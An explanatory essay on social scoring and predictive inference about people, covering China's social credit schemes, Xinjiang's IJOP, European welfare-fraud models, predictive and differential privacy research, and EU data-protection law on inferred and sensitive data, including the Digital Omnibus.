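Sesame Credit did infer things about people, using their shopping and social behavior as well as their financial history. Its technology director, Li Yingyun, told the Chinese magazine Caixin in 2015 that someone who played video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, while someone who often bought diapers was probably a parent and so more likely to be responsible. Kroger makes the same kind of inference from groceries, but Sesame Credit also used the inferred trait to predict whether someone would repay a loan.

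According to Daum, the Sesame Credit score predicted repayment poorly. The company behind it also had a conflict of interest, because the score depended heavily on how much people spent on the company's own products. China's central bank let eight companies, including this one, prepare to become credit reporting agencies, but concluded that none qualified. It later licensed a new agency in which all eight hold shares.

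| Part of the system | What it uses | Does it infer anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | Rulings on unpaid debts and fines | Only a court's finding that the debtor could pay |
| Agency blacklists | Serious violations in each agency's field | No |
| Meritown's points (2019) | Official records and reports by neighborhood staff | No prediction, but one grade for unrelated acts |
| Sesame Credit | Payments, shopping and social behavior | Yes, how likely a person is to repay |

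### The rules since 2025

In March 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council issued new guidelines (republished in full in 2026 by the Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission in Chongqing). Local governments may still rate individuals, but only to help decide who gets rewards, and the ratings may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any punishment that takes away a person's rights must be based on national law or on national or local regulations. The guidelines also expand the system by adding blacklists for areas such as real estate and the internet. Larry Catá Backer, a legal scholar, argues in a 2025 commentary that the guidelines are more cautious than the 2014 plan and more closely tied to law, but still aim to manage social relations as well as markets.

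The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has also defined what counts as credit information. Its *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025) has 13 categories, including court judgments, permits, penalties, professional qualifications and awards for volunteers. Agencies may not add anything else unless a law, regulation or central policy allows it. The catalogue includes some ratings, mainly of companies and professionals, such as points for individual tax advisers. A companion document, the *National Basic List of Punishments for Untrustworthiness* (2025), contains 14 measures, including limits on spending, leaving the country and continuing in education. According to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), the NDRC replaced both in April 2026 with editions that have the same number of categories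 and measures and are valid for two years.

China has no national social credit law. The government circulated a first draft internally in 2020 and published one for comment in 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan, as revised in April, does not include it. Cities continue to make their own rules. The Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *Social Credit Regulations* (2026), which Liaoning province approved in July, define social credit as how well people and organizations keep their legal and contractual obligations.

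### Does approval amount to consent?

Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin surveyed 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65 in early 2018, using a sample that matched China's online population by age, gender and region. She reports in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and older people were the most favorable.

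People in an authoritarian state may not answer a survey honestly. Kostka acknowledges this, but notes that half of all respondents approved strongly and that 15 interviews gave a similar picture. The interviews add little evidence, because the people interviewed had the same reasons to be careful.

Even sincere approval is not the specific, freely given agreement that consent requires. Kostka's respondents gave opinions about systems that also affect other people. Majority approval can be a good reason to pass a law, but the majority cannot consent for the minority. Consent also requires knowing about the system, and only 11% of respondents in places with a government pilot knew they were part of one. Some of the others may never have been enrolled, but anyone enrolled without knowing it had not consented.

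More than 80% of respondents used a commercial system such as Sesame Credit. Signing up for one is closer to consent, although the companies did not reveal how they calculated scores. FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* reports that most respondents believed Chinese intelligence agencies could get their data anyway. People who think refusing would change nothing may accept the benefits without making much of a choice.

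Approval also depends on what people have heard. *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg, 2020) surveyed 215 students in mainland China about a score that would combine many kinds of behavior and determine, for instance, who could book high-speed trains. At first 53% were in favor, but only 29% were after reading a neutral account of the benefits and risks. The study had no control group that answered twice without reading anything. But Taiwanese students did not change their answers and German students became slightly more positive, so the repeated question probably does not explain the drop.

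Xu, Kostka and Cao ran a randomized experiment with 750 students at three Chinese universities. Learning that the system could punish critics of the government reduced support by 12%. Average support was 7.5 out of 10, so a drop of that size would bring it to about 6.6. Students would still lean in favor, which suggests that ignorance explains only part of the approval. But people had little chance to learn about the risks from official sources, since only 2.8% of the 646 state media reports the researchers analyzed were negative.

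### The policing platform in Xinjiang

A separate system in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, is much closer to the popular picture. Police in the region, where many Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data about residents and pick out people to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used with the platform. Cure53, a German security company, helped reverse-engineer the app to work out from its code what it does.

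The app had officials record everything from people's blood type to their religious practices. It flagged people who rarely socialized with their neighbors, avoided the front door, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Officials might have to investigate someone for using too much electricity or putting gas in someone else's car.

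Much of this behavior is legal. A court's blacklist punishes someone for an unpaid debt, but IJOP treats ordinary acts as signs of a future threat. The rules Human Rights Watch found were simple, of the form "if A, then investigate", but it examined the app and not the central computer system, which may use more complicated methods.

According to a leaked government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. Terrorist attacks are so rare that nearly all such flags must have been false alarms. The authorities could not have learned this from the results, because a harmless detainee who commits no attack looks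 the same as a dangerous one whom the camp stopped.

### Fraud scores in European welfare offices

Several European governments have used models to predict who might be cheating the welfare system, though they do not grade their citizens' general trustworthiness. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let agencies combine 17 kinds of data, including data on work, taxes, debts, housing and education. It then flagged people for possible investigation. Agencies did not need anyone's consent, because a law authorized them to use the data.

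In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people affected nor the court could check them. The court did not find the predictions inaccurate, since it had no way to test them. The law also did not require the government to tell people they had been flagged. Agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighborhoods, and the court saw a danger that it would unintentionally discriminate against poorer people and immigrants.

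The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for their risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not know why those applications had scored high. The authority often demanded that parents repay the full benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because strict repayment rules and officials' suspicions of fraud had already harmed many families who never had a high score.

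In *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty criticized Denmark's welfare agency, which used up to 60 models to look for fraud. One of them, called "Really Single", searched for unusual living arrangements to find people who might be hiding a partner. Another looked at ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty also joined a legal challenge to a French family benefits score that rose if a person had a low income, was unemployed or lived in a poor area.

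European welfare-fraud models rely more on prediction than most Chinese blacklists do. Danish authorities may investigate a claimant for living in an unusual household, whereas a Chinese debtor is blacklisted because of a court ruling. But being flagged in Europe normally leads to an inquiry rather than directly to a penalty, and people can challenge the agency before an independent court, as the SyRI case showed.

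### What the EU ban on social scoring covers

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring by public bodies and companies since February 2025, when the Act's ban on certain crime predictions also took effect. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behavior or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to harmful treatment that either happens in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

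A city that used AI to collect reports of littering and then denied people loans would probably break the first rule. A fraud score based on relevant benefit records could be lawful. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission considers it prohibited for a welfare agency to estimate the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or behavior on social media. Amnesty argued that the Danish system probably falls under the ban too, but the Danish agency disagreed.

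Credit scoring based on financial records also remains lawful, though the Act classes it as high-risk, and a judgment on German credit scores confirmed that the GDPR limits how lenders can rely on it. Systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits are also high-risk.

The ban might not cover the Chinese system that inspired much of the fear of social scoring. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its explanatory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Meritown's system of 389 rules fits that description. The Xinjiang app's simple rules perhaps fit it too, and the app might also fall under the Act's national security exemption. A European city could therefore copy Meritown's points system without breaking this ban, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR and human rights law.

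## How can a system infer things about people who gave it no data?

A predictive model applies what it learned from other people's records, so it may still make a fairly accurate guess about someone who hides an illness from a store or never joins a social network. Meritown's officials, by contrast, scored residents on records of their own conduct, so an adult with no such records kept the starting 1,000 points.

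### What volunteers reveal about everyone else

Suppose a supermarket starts a free program for customers with diabetes, and 10,000 people join. The store checks their loyalty card records and finds that 60% of them follow a pattern, such as buying sugar-free sweets, foot cream and small cartons of juice in the same month. Another million customers have told the store nothing about their health, but their card records show that 80,000 of them follow the same pattern.

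The store can estimate how often the pattern is right without asking any of the million customers whether they have diabetes. Suppose public statistics suggest that 10% of them, or 100,000 people, have it. If those people shop as the volunteers do, about 60,000 of them follow the pattern, so about 75% of the 80,000 flagged customers would have diabetes.

One of the 60,000, whom we can call Ana, stayed out of the program to keep her diabetes private. If she had joined, the 60% figure would have changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if nine in ten volunteers had also refused, the store's estimate would usually have been within three percentage points of 60%. To avoid the flag, Ana would have to shop differently or stop using her card and lose the discounts.

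A few people's disclosures can determine what companies can infer about everyone else, which Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call "the tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. In their example, analysts at the US retailer Target studied the purchases of the small group of customers who used its baby shower registry, then searched other customers' records for similar purchases to find women who were probably pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that a person's refusal to consent matters less as the people who do consent become a more representative sample.

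However, volunteers are often unrepresentative. People who join a diabetes program may have just been diagnosed and changed their diet. If only 40% of the other customers with diabetes followed the pattern, the flag would be right half the time, but the store's analysts would still expect 75% and could not detect the mistake from those customers' purchase records.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2023) points out in *Predictive privacy* that if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company still has millions of examples from which to train a model that predicts it for everyone else. The training data do not need to include names, so anonymizing them does not protect the people the model is later used on.

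Under Mühlhoff's definition, an organization violates people's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction does not have to be correct, since an insurer could charge more to both Ana and a flagged customer who does not have diabetes. The definition is very broad. Mühlhoff accepts that prediction has beneficial uses, but a hospital that searched its records for patients at risk and offered them extra care would also violate their predictive privacy if they did not know about the search.

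### What friends and contacts reveal

A social network can make guesses about people who have never used it, because its members upload their phone contacts. If three members' address books contain the same unfamiliar number, the company can infer that the number's owner probably knows all three. If all three live in Leeds, the owner probably does too. Such guesses work because people tend to resemble their friends. In 2009, according to *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023), Jernigan and Mistree showed that a Facebook user's sexual orientation could be inferred from the user's social network.

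Critics call such a file a shadow profile. The campaign group Europe-vs-Facebook complained about Facebook's shadow profiles in 2011. Garcia recounts in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that a bug exposed private information about 6 million users in 2013, and some of them noticed mobile numbers in their shadow profiles.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used data from Friendster, a defunct social network, to test what a network could have predicted about people outside it. For different stages of Friendster's growth, he treated people who joined later as outsiders and predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status from the friends who had already joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other. This may be because the two percentages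 multiply. If 10% of someone's 100 friends are members and 10% of those members share their contacts, the company can link that person to one friend. If both percentages double, it can link the person to four.

The Friendster data did not show who had shared their contacts, so the researchers had to make assumptions. Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, addressed this by treating anyone who had posted from Twitter's phone app as having shared theirs. They sampled 1,017 users and could locate 630 of them. They guessed that each person lived in the most common city among friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had used the app. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for guesses based on randomly chosen users. The guessed city was correct 32% of the time.

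Random users scattered around the world are an easy baseline to beat. The researchers also identified people's friends from whom they mentioned after joining Twitter, so some of those friendships may have begun there. In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia cautions that his Friendster study shows only that networks could build such profiles, not that they are doing so.

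### How much a few contacts' messages can predict

Friends' messages may also help predict what a person will write. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. They estimated how often the best possible program could guess a user's next word. For each word, they measured the shortest run of words starting there that had not already appeared in a contact's tweets. Long runs mean that the contact's tweets are a good guide to the user's. The uncertainty about the next word, in bits, is then

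h = N log₂ M / ΣΛᵢ,

where N is the number of words the user wrote, M is the number the contact wrote, and Λᵢ is the length of the run starting at word i. An uncertainty of h bits makes the next word as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2^h words. For users' own past tweets, h was about 6.6, which corresponds to roughly 97 words out of a typical vocabulary of 5,000. The researchers converted these values into the highest success rate any program could achieve.

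| Text available to the program | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's own past tweets | about 53% |
| Tweets from unrelated users | 51.2% |
| Contacts' tweets | 60.8% |
| Contacts' tweets and the user's own | 64.0% |

The last three figures are estimates of the limit as the number of other accounts grows. In the observed data, tweets from eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the user's own tweets. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that contacts alone offer about 95% of the achievable accuracy (60.8 out of 64.0), so a network could keep most of its ability to predict someone who deletes an account.

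The 95% figure makes friends look more revealing than they are. Much of English is predictable, and people discuss the same news, so even unrelated users' tweets allow a success rate of 51.2%. Above that baseline, contacts supply 9.6 of the 12.8 available percentage points, or 75%. The figures also measure only how well words can be predicted, and a program that guesses someone's next word may still be wrong about their health or politics. Bagrow and colleagues add that friends' messages become a poorer guide after a person leaves the network, partly because the friends no longer interact with that person there.

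Sometimes a system gets a person's data through a friend's consent and doesn't need to infer it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected data from an app that about 270,000 people downloaded. Through their connections, the firm obtained about 87 million Facebook profiles, more than 300 for each of those people. According to Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the data were used to train a program that targeted political advertisements.

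### How harmless facts combine

Suppose 2% of a store's customers have a certain illness and are twice as likely as other customers to buy a particular tea. A customer who buys the tea has only about a 4% chance of having the illness, but each further independent clue of the same strength doubles the odds again. With three clues the chance is about 14%, with five about 40%, and with ten about 95%.

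In practice, clues overlap. Someone who buys one herbal tea probably buys others, so the tenth tea adds much less information than the first. The store also has to learn from somebody that people with the illness buy the tea, which usually means that some customers have disclosed their illness.

Details that seem harmless can also identify a person in supposedly anonymous records. In the 1990s Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependents, after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found Governor William Weld's record by matching the remaining details with a public voter list. Six people in his city had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had recognized the general problem in 1983,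 when it ruled that no data is irrelevant.

Combining data from a network's members can even reveal relationships between two non-members. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, combined the friendships among members with the members' email contacts outside the network. They could often predict from this data whether two non-members who knew the same member also knew each other, although neither source recorded such ties. They tested this on samples of Facebook data, simulating how the network grew.

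Combining clues works only if they are related to the trait being inferred. Yang and Li's picture task, for example, revealed almost nothing about conscientiousness. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) challenges the belief, easily drawn from the earlier examples, that AI can infer anything from anything. If that belief were true, it would make little sense for the law to protect health data more strictly than shopping data.

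### Differential privacy and the smoker

In computer science, differential privacy is a precise way of protecting people whose records are in a dataset. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains its purpose with a story about a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise whether or not her data were in the study. The harm therefore comes from the finding, not from her taking part. The finding also helps her by leading her to join a program to quit smoking. Differential privacy aims to ensure that a study can harm Mary only through its conclusions.

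Formally, a program K that adds randomness to its results is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, each result is almost as likely with a given person's record as without it. The supermarket could achieve this by adding random noise to its count of volunteers who follow the shopping pattern. The noise would come from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. If the noise averages 10 in size, ε is 0.1, and one volunteer's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

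The store might then see a count of 5,991 or 6,012 instead of 6,000. The volunteers have strong protection, but the estimate is still about 60%, so the store still flags Ana. The noise would hide the pattern only if the group were very small. For example, if 12 of 20 volunteers followed it, an error of 10 would make the count useless.

Each further release weakens the guarantee. Ten such counts could bring the total ε to 1, at which one person's record can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, since it depends on how much privacy loss people accept over a lifetime.

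Differential privacy deliberately does not protect people who gave no data from inferences based on other people's records. An older approach compared what someone could learn about a person before and after a data release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that under this approach, any general discovery, such as that smoking causes cancer, would count as a privacy violation. Differential privacy avoids this problem by comparing releases with and without the person's own record.

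Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, examine how much a differentially private system can still disclose about individuals through other people's records. Mühlhoff, in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, goes further and calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists", because a promise of strong anonymity makes people more willing to supply the data that companies use to predict things about others. He also suspects that the industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, but gives no direct evidence.

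### Does learning general facts wrong anyone?

The disagreement became public when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. They found the predictions as accurate with the differentially private data as with the older version, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

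Ten experts replied in Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues' *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). They argue that if we learn that a 40-year-old Mr. S smokes, research done before he was born lets us conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. That research did not violate his privacy, they write, and "to conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack". The census prediction likewise reflects how names and places relate to ethnicity across a population, and it would change if the person moved or took another name.

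This argument defends learning general facts better than it defends applying them to particular people. An insurer that raises Mr. S's premium makes a decision about him, which the researchers who linked smoking to cancer did not. People may take little comfort in knowing that a different surname or neighborhood would change a prediction about them, since neither is easy to change. Mary could also read the study and stop smoking, but the store's pattern is secret, and buying different groceries would not cure Ana's diabetes.

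Viljoen, a legal scholar, argues that the law pays too much attention to the "vertical" relation between a person and the company collecting that person's data. Much of the data's value comes from the "horizontal" relation between the person and others who share some feature. Viljoen imagines a company whose software helps police identify gang members by their tattoos. Adam's photo helps train the software, and officers then use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

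If the police photographed Adam's tattoo while he was in custody, giving him a right to refuse would probably protect Ben too, because Adam would use it. But suppose Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past and posts the photo himself, labeled as gang-related, to help identify other members. Adam has agreed to exactly this use, and Ben faces the same consequences. Economists would call the effect on Ben an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. Viljoen accepts the description but notes that a factory would eliminate its pollution if it could do so for free, whereas the company wants the data in order to make predictions about people like Ben.

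Viljoen argues that data collection is wrong when it creates or deepens unjust inequality, even if everyone consented. US immigration agencies bought phone location data from the company Venntel to find and arrest people they suspected of being undocumented. The data came from ordinary apps, such as games and weather services, that tracked millions of people. Those apps may have treated all their users alike, but undocumented immigrants faced a risk of arrest that other users did not. Getting better consent from every user would not have removed that difference.

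This theory does not imply that the study that raised Mary's premiums was wrong, since Viljoen also wants the law to make room for socially beneficial uses of data. But applying the theory requires judging which inequalities are unjust, and people will disagree about that. Someone who thinks the software helps police prevent violence may see Adam's post as a public service, and will want to know how often the people the software flags really are gang members. Adam's consent cannot settle that disagreement for everyone with the same tattoo, which is why Viljoen favors collective decisions about data over individual control.

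## Is an inference about a person that person's data in law?

The supermarket flagged Ana as probably diabetic without asking her. Data protection law gives people rights over their data, so her say over the flag depends on whether the law counts it as hers. In the European Union it generally does. EU judges have also ruled that data someone could use to infer a sensitive fact, such as an illness, can get the same strict protection as the fact itself. As a result, it is hard to find data that do not qualify for that protection.

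### What counts as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (Article 4(1)), meaning a human being and not a company. The definition does not depend on how an organization got the information, so an inference can qualify just as data typed into a form can. In both cases, the information must relate to a person who can be identified.

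The Article 29 Working Party explained the words "relating to" in the definition of personal data in *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data*, which lawyers still use as a starting point. Information can relate to a person through its content, as with a patient's test results. It can also do so through its purpose, if someone is likely to use it to evaluate a person or influence their behavior, or through its result, if using it is likely to affect a person's rights or interests. Any one of these is enough. In one example, a taxi company tracks its cars by satellite to send the nearest one to each customer. The tracking data also show whether drivers speed or take sensible routes, so they relate to the drivers as well as the cars.

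The opinion also counts assessments as personal data, whether or not they are true. Its examples include statements that someone is a reliable borrower or is not expected to die soon.

Ana's flag meets the test through its content, and the store's use of it could meet the other two criteria. The pattern behind the flag does not meet the test, because the fact that 60% of the volunteers with diabetes shop in a certain way describes a group and identifies nobody. The pattern produces personal data only when the store applies it to a particular customer, so Ana has rights over the flag but not over the pattern.

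### From legal analysis to exam comments

The EU Court of Justice, which has the final word on what EU law means, at first took a narrower view. In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memos in which case officers explained how the law applied to them. The court ruled that the facts about an applicant in a memo, such as their date of birth and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that people have a right to see their data so that they can check it and have mistakes corrected, and that applicants cannot check a legal analysis in this way. The Dutch authorities could therefore withhold the analysis and give applicants a full summary of the facts.

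This ruling left it unclear whether predictions are personal data. A predictive model also applies a general rule to facts about a person, and nobody can check a forecast of what someone will do until the time comes.

The Court of Justice removed much of the doubt about this question in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same exam four times and asked the professional body that ran it for his marked script. It refused, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that exam scripts were not generally personal data. The Court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. Nowak's answers reflected his knowledge and how he thought, and the examiner's comments assessed his performance and could affect his career. Both were therefore his personal data,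 and the comments were also the examiner's.

An examiner's comment is an inference about a candidate's ability, so the same reasoning applies to a score that a program computes. In a 2023 case about CRIF, an Austrian credit agency, the court said more explicitly that personal data include information produced by processing other data, such as an assessment of whether someone is able and willing to pay.

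But *YS* still stands, and the court in *Nowak* treated it as a different kind of case. A welfare agency's fraud score for a claimant would be the claimant's personal data, but a lawyer's memo on whether the score justified an investigation might not be.

### When the answer depends on who holds the data

The other half of the definition concerns identification. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with random codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the list linking codes to names. Such data are called pseudonymised, because someone still holds that list. Several people complained that the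 SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, reprimanded the SRB.

The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. Whether they are personal data for a particular holder depends on whether that holder has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The comments might therefore not have been personal data for Deloitte, but they were for the SRB, which had to tell the commenters about the transfer when it collected their comments.

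The same inference can therefore be Ana's personal data in one company's files and not in another's. This matters because an advertiser that recognizes Ana's browser by a code can show her ads for glucose monitors without knowing her name. The GDPR's explanatory text mentions "singling out" as a means of identification, and in *IAB Europe* (2024) the court held that a string of characters recording someone's advertising choices was personal data if it could reasonably be linked to an identifier such as an IP address. So the GDPR will often bind a company that can single out a browser, though the court has not settled every such case.

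### When an inference reveals something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company's ordinary business interests can justify using other personal data, but not special category data. The ban covers data "revealing" things such as political opinions or religious beliefs, and data "concerning" a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. Some readers took "concerning" to require a more direct link between the data and the trait than "revealing" does.

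In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals a sensitive fact only through comparison or deduction. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. One director, whom the court calls OT, refused to file one. A spouse's name doesn't state a person's sexual orientation, but readers can usually deduce it, so the court held that publishing the name was processing of special category data.

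In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court applied this approach to browsing. Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook linking users' activity on other websites and apps to their accounts. The court held that linking someone's account to their visits to a gay dating site or a political party's website, for example, can be processing of sensitive data. This is so even if the information is incorrect or Facebook wasn't trying to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

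The rule that accuracy does not matter makes sense from the user's point of view, since someone wrongly labeled as gay or ill can suffer as much as someone correctly labeled. But it makes the ban's scope harder to define, because almost any record could support a wrong guess.

*Lindenapotheke* (2024) extended the reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued him for using customers' health data without their explicit consent. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, had recommended ruling that the orders were not health data, because conclusions drawn from them were too speculative when a customer might be buying for someone else. The court ruled that the orders were health data, even though it was only probable that the medicine was for the buyer.

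### If everything is sensitive

The court did not say how probable a sensitive conclusion has to be. In the earlier tea example, ten purchases together make an illness very likely, even though a single purchase can reveal almost nothing about the customer's health. The full list is plainly sensitive, but the store cannot point to the purchase that made it so. An unchanged list can also become sensitive if someone discovers a new pattern that makes it more revealing.

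Read literally, the rulings would cover much ordinary business. A bakery that delivers gluten-free bread has data that suggest celiac disease. An employer's list of emergency contacts often contains spouses' names, which can suggest sexual orientation. If all of this is special category data, the bakery would need explicit consent to deliver the bread, and customers would have another notice to click through. Regulators could not enforce such a rule everywhere, so they would choose which cases to pursue.

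The rule could be narrowed in several ways, but each leaves something out. One is to count only data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, but this would exclude the spouse's name in *OT* and most of what predictive models do. Another is to set a minimum probability, but this would give people the least protection when a company acts on a bad guess. The UK's data protection regulator, which no longer has to follow the EU court, considers how certain an inference is and whether the organization is deliberately drawing it. This approach would exempt the bakery but still cover a store that tries to identify diabetics. However, a company could build up revealing records for years under the ordinary rules and decide later to analyze them.

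The judgments can perhaps be read more narrowly. Medicines, dating sites and spouses are all obviously connected to the sensitive fact, and the court has not ruled on a model that combines many weak clues. A supermarket's lawyer could argue that groceries are different, but that argument no longer works once the store has labeled a customer "probably diabetic", because the label itself concerns the customer's health.

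### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal aims to reduce cookie banners, partly by letting people make their choices once in their browser settings, and to clarify when pseudonymised data stop being personal, while keeping the core of the GDPR intact.

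The Commission wanted to amend the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organization that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person. Suppose Ana's store replaces names with codes and sends its shopping records to an independent analytics firm, which gives each code a diabetes score. The two approaches would differ once the firm returned the scores to the store.

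| Who holds the scores | Under the court's rulings | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The store, which knows the names | Personal data | Personal data |
| The firm, if it cannot identify customers and keeps the scores to itself | Not personal data | Not personal data |
| The firm, once it sends the scores to the store | Probably personal data, at least indirectly | Not personal data for the firm |

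The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, criticized the change in a joint opinion with the EDPS in February 2026. They pointed out that the court in *EDPS v SRB* had also said that impersonal data can become personal when the holder makes them available to someone who can identify the person. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they also objected to a definition that states what personal data are not, and to letting the Commission decide later by decree when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

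The law firm Squire Patton Boggs defended the idea behind the proposal in *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026). It argues that the court has long judged identifiability from the position of whoever holds the data, so the Commission's principle was not new. But it accepts that the sentence about later recipients could cause uncertainty, and that the law should cover people whom a company can single out without naming. The authorities have the stronger case on that sentence, because it would let a company that specializes in making inferences about people avoid the GDPR by never learning their names.

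Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a leaked draft with new definitions of personal and sensitive data. The draft would have limited most of the stricter protection for sensitive data to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact about a specific person. Facts that someone could only deduce, such as a pregnancy from a shopping list, would have had only the GDPR's ordinary protection. This change, which did not reach the official proposal, would have reversed much of *OT* and *Lindenapotheke* and solved the bakery's problem, but it would also have weakened protection against the inferences people have most reason to fear.

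The Commission's published version left the list of sensitive data alone and added two exceptions to the ban. One covers biometric checks, such as face recognition, that confirm a person's identity, if the person controls the data or the key to them. The other concerns AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that sensitive data may remain in a model's training data even though the developer does not need them. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it identifies. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the model from using the data to produce outputs or disclosing them to others. A developer that needs sensitive data for its purpose, such as a company training a model to detect depression, could not rely on this exception.

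This exception has the same problem as the court's rulings. A developer can search its training text for explicit statements of illness or religion, but it cannot find every passage from which a capable reader could deduce them. The exception also concerns data left over from training. Later asking the model to guess a stranger's religion from the stranger's messages is a new use of that person's data and would need its own justification.

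EU governments, negotiating in the Council, soon dropped the new definition in their compromise text of 20 February 2026 and instead asked the European Data Protection Board to write guidelines on pseudonymisation. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the removal. The definition was still missing from the text of 21 May, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists it among the three of four main GDPR reforms that the governments had deleted by then. The article disagrees with EDRi and complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

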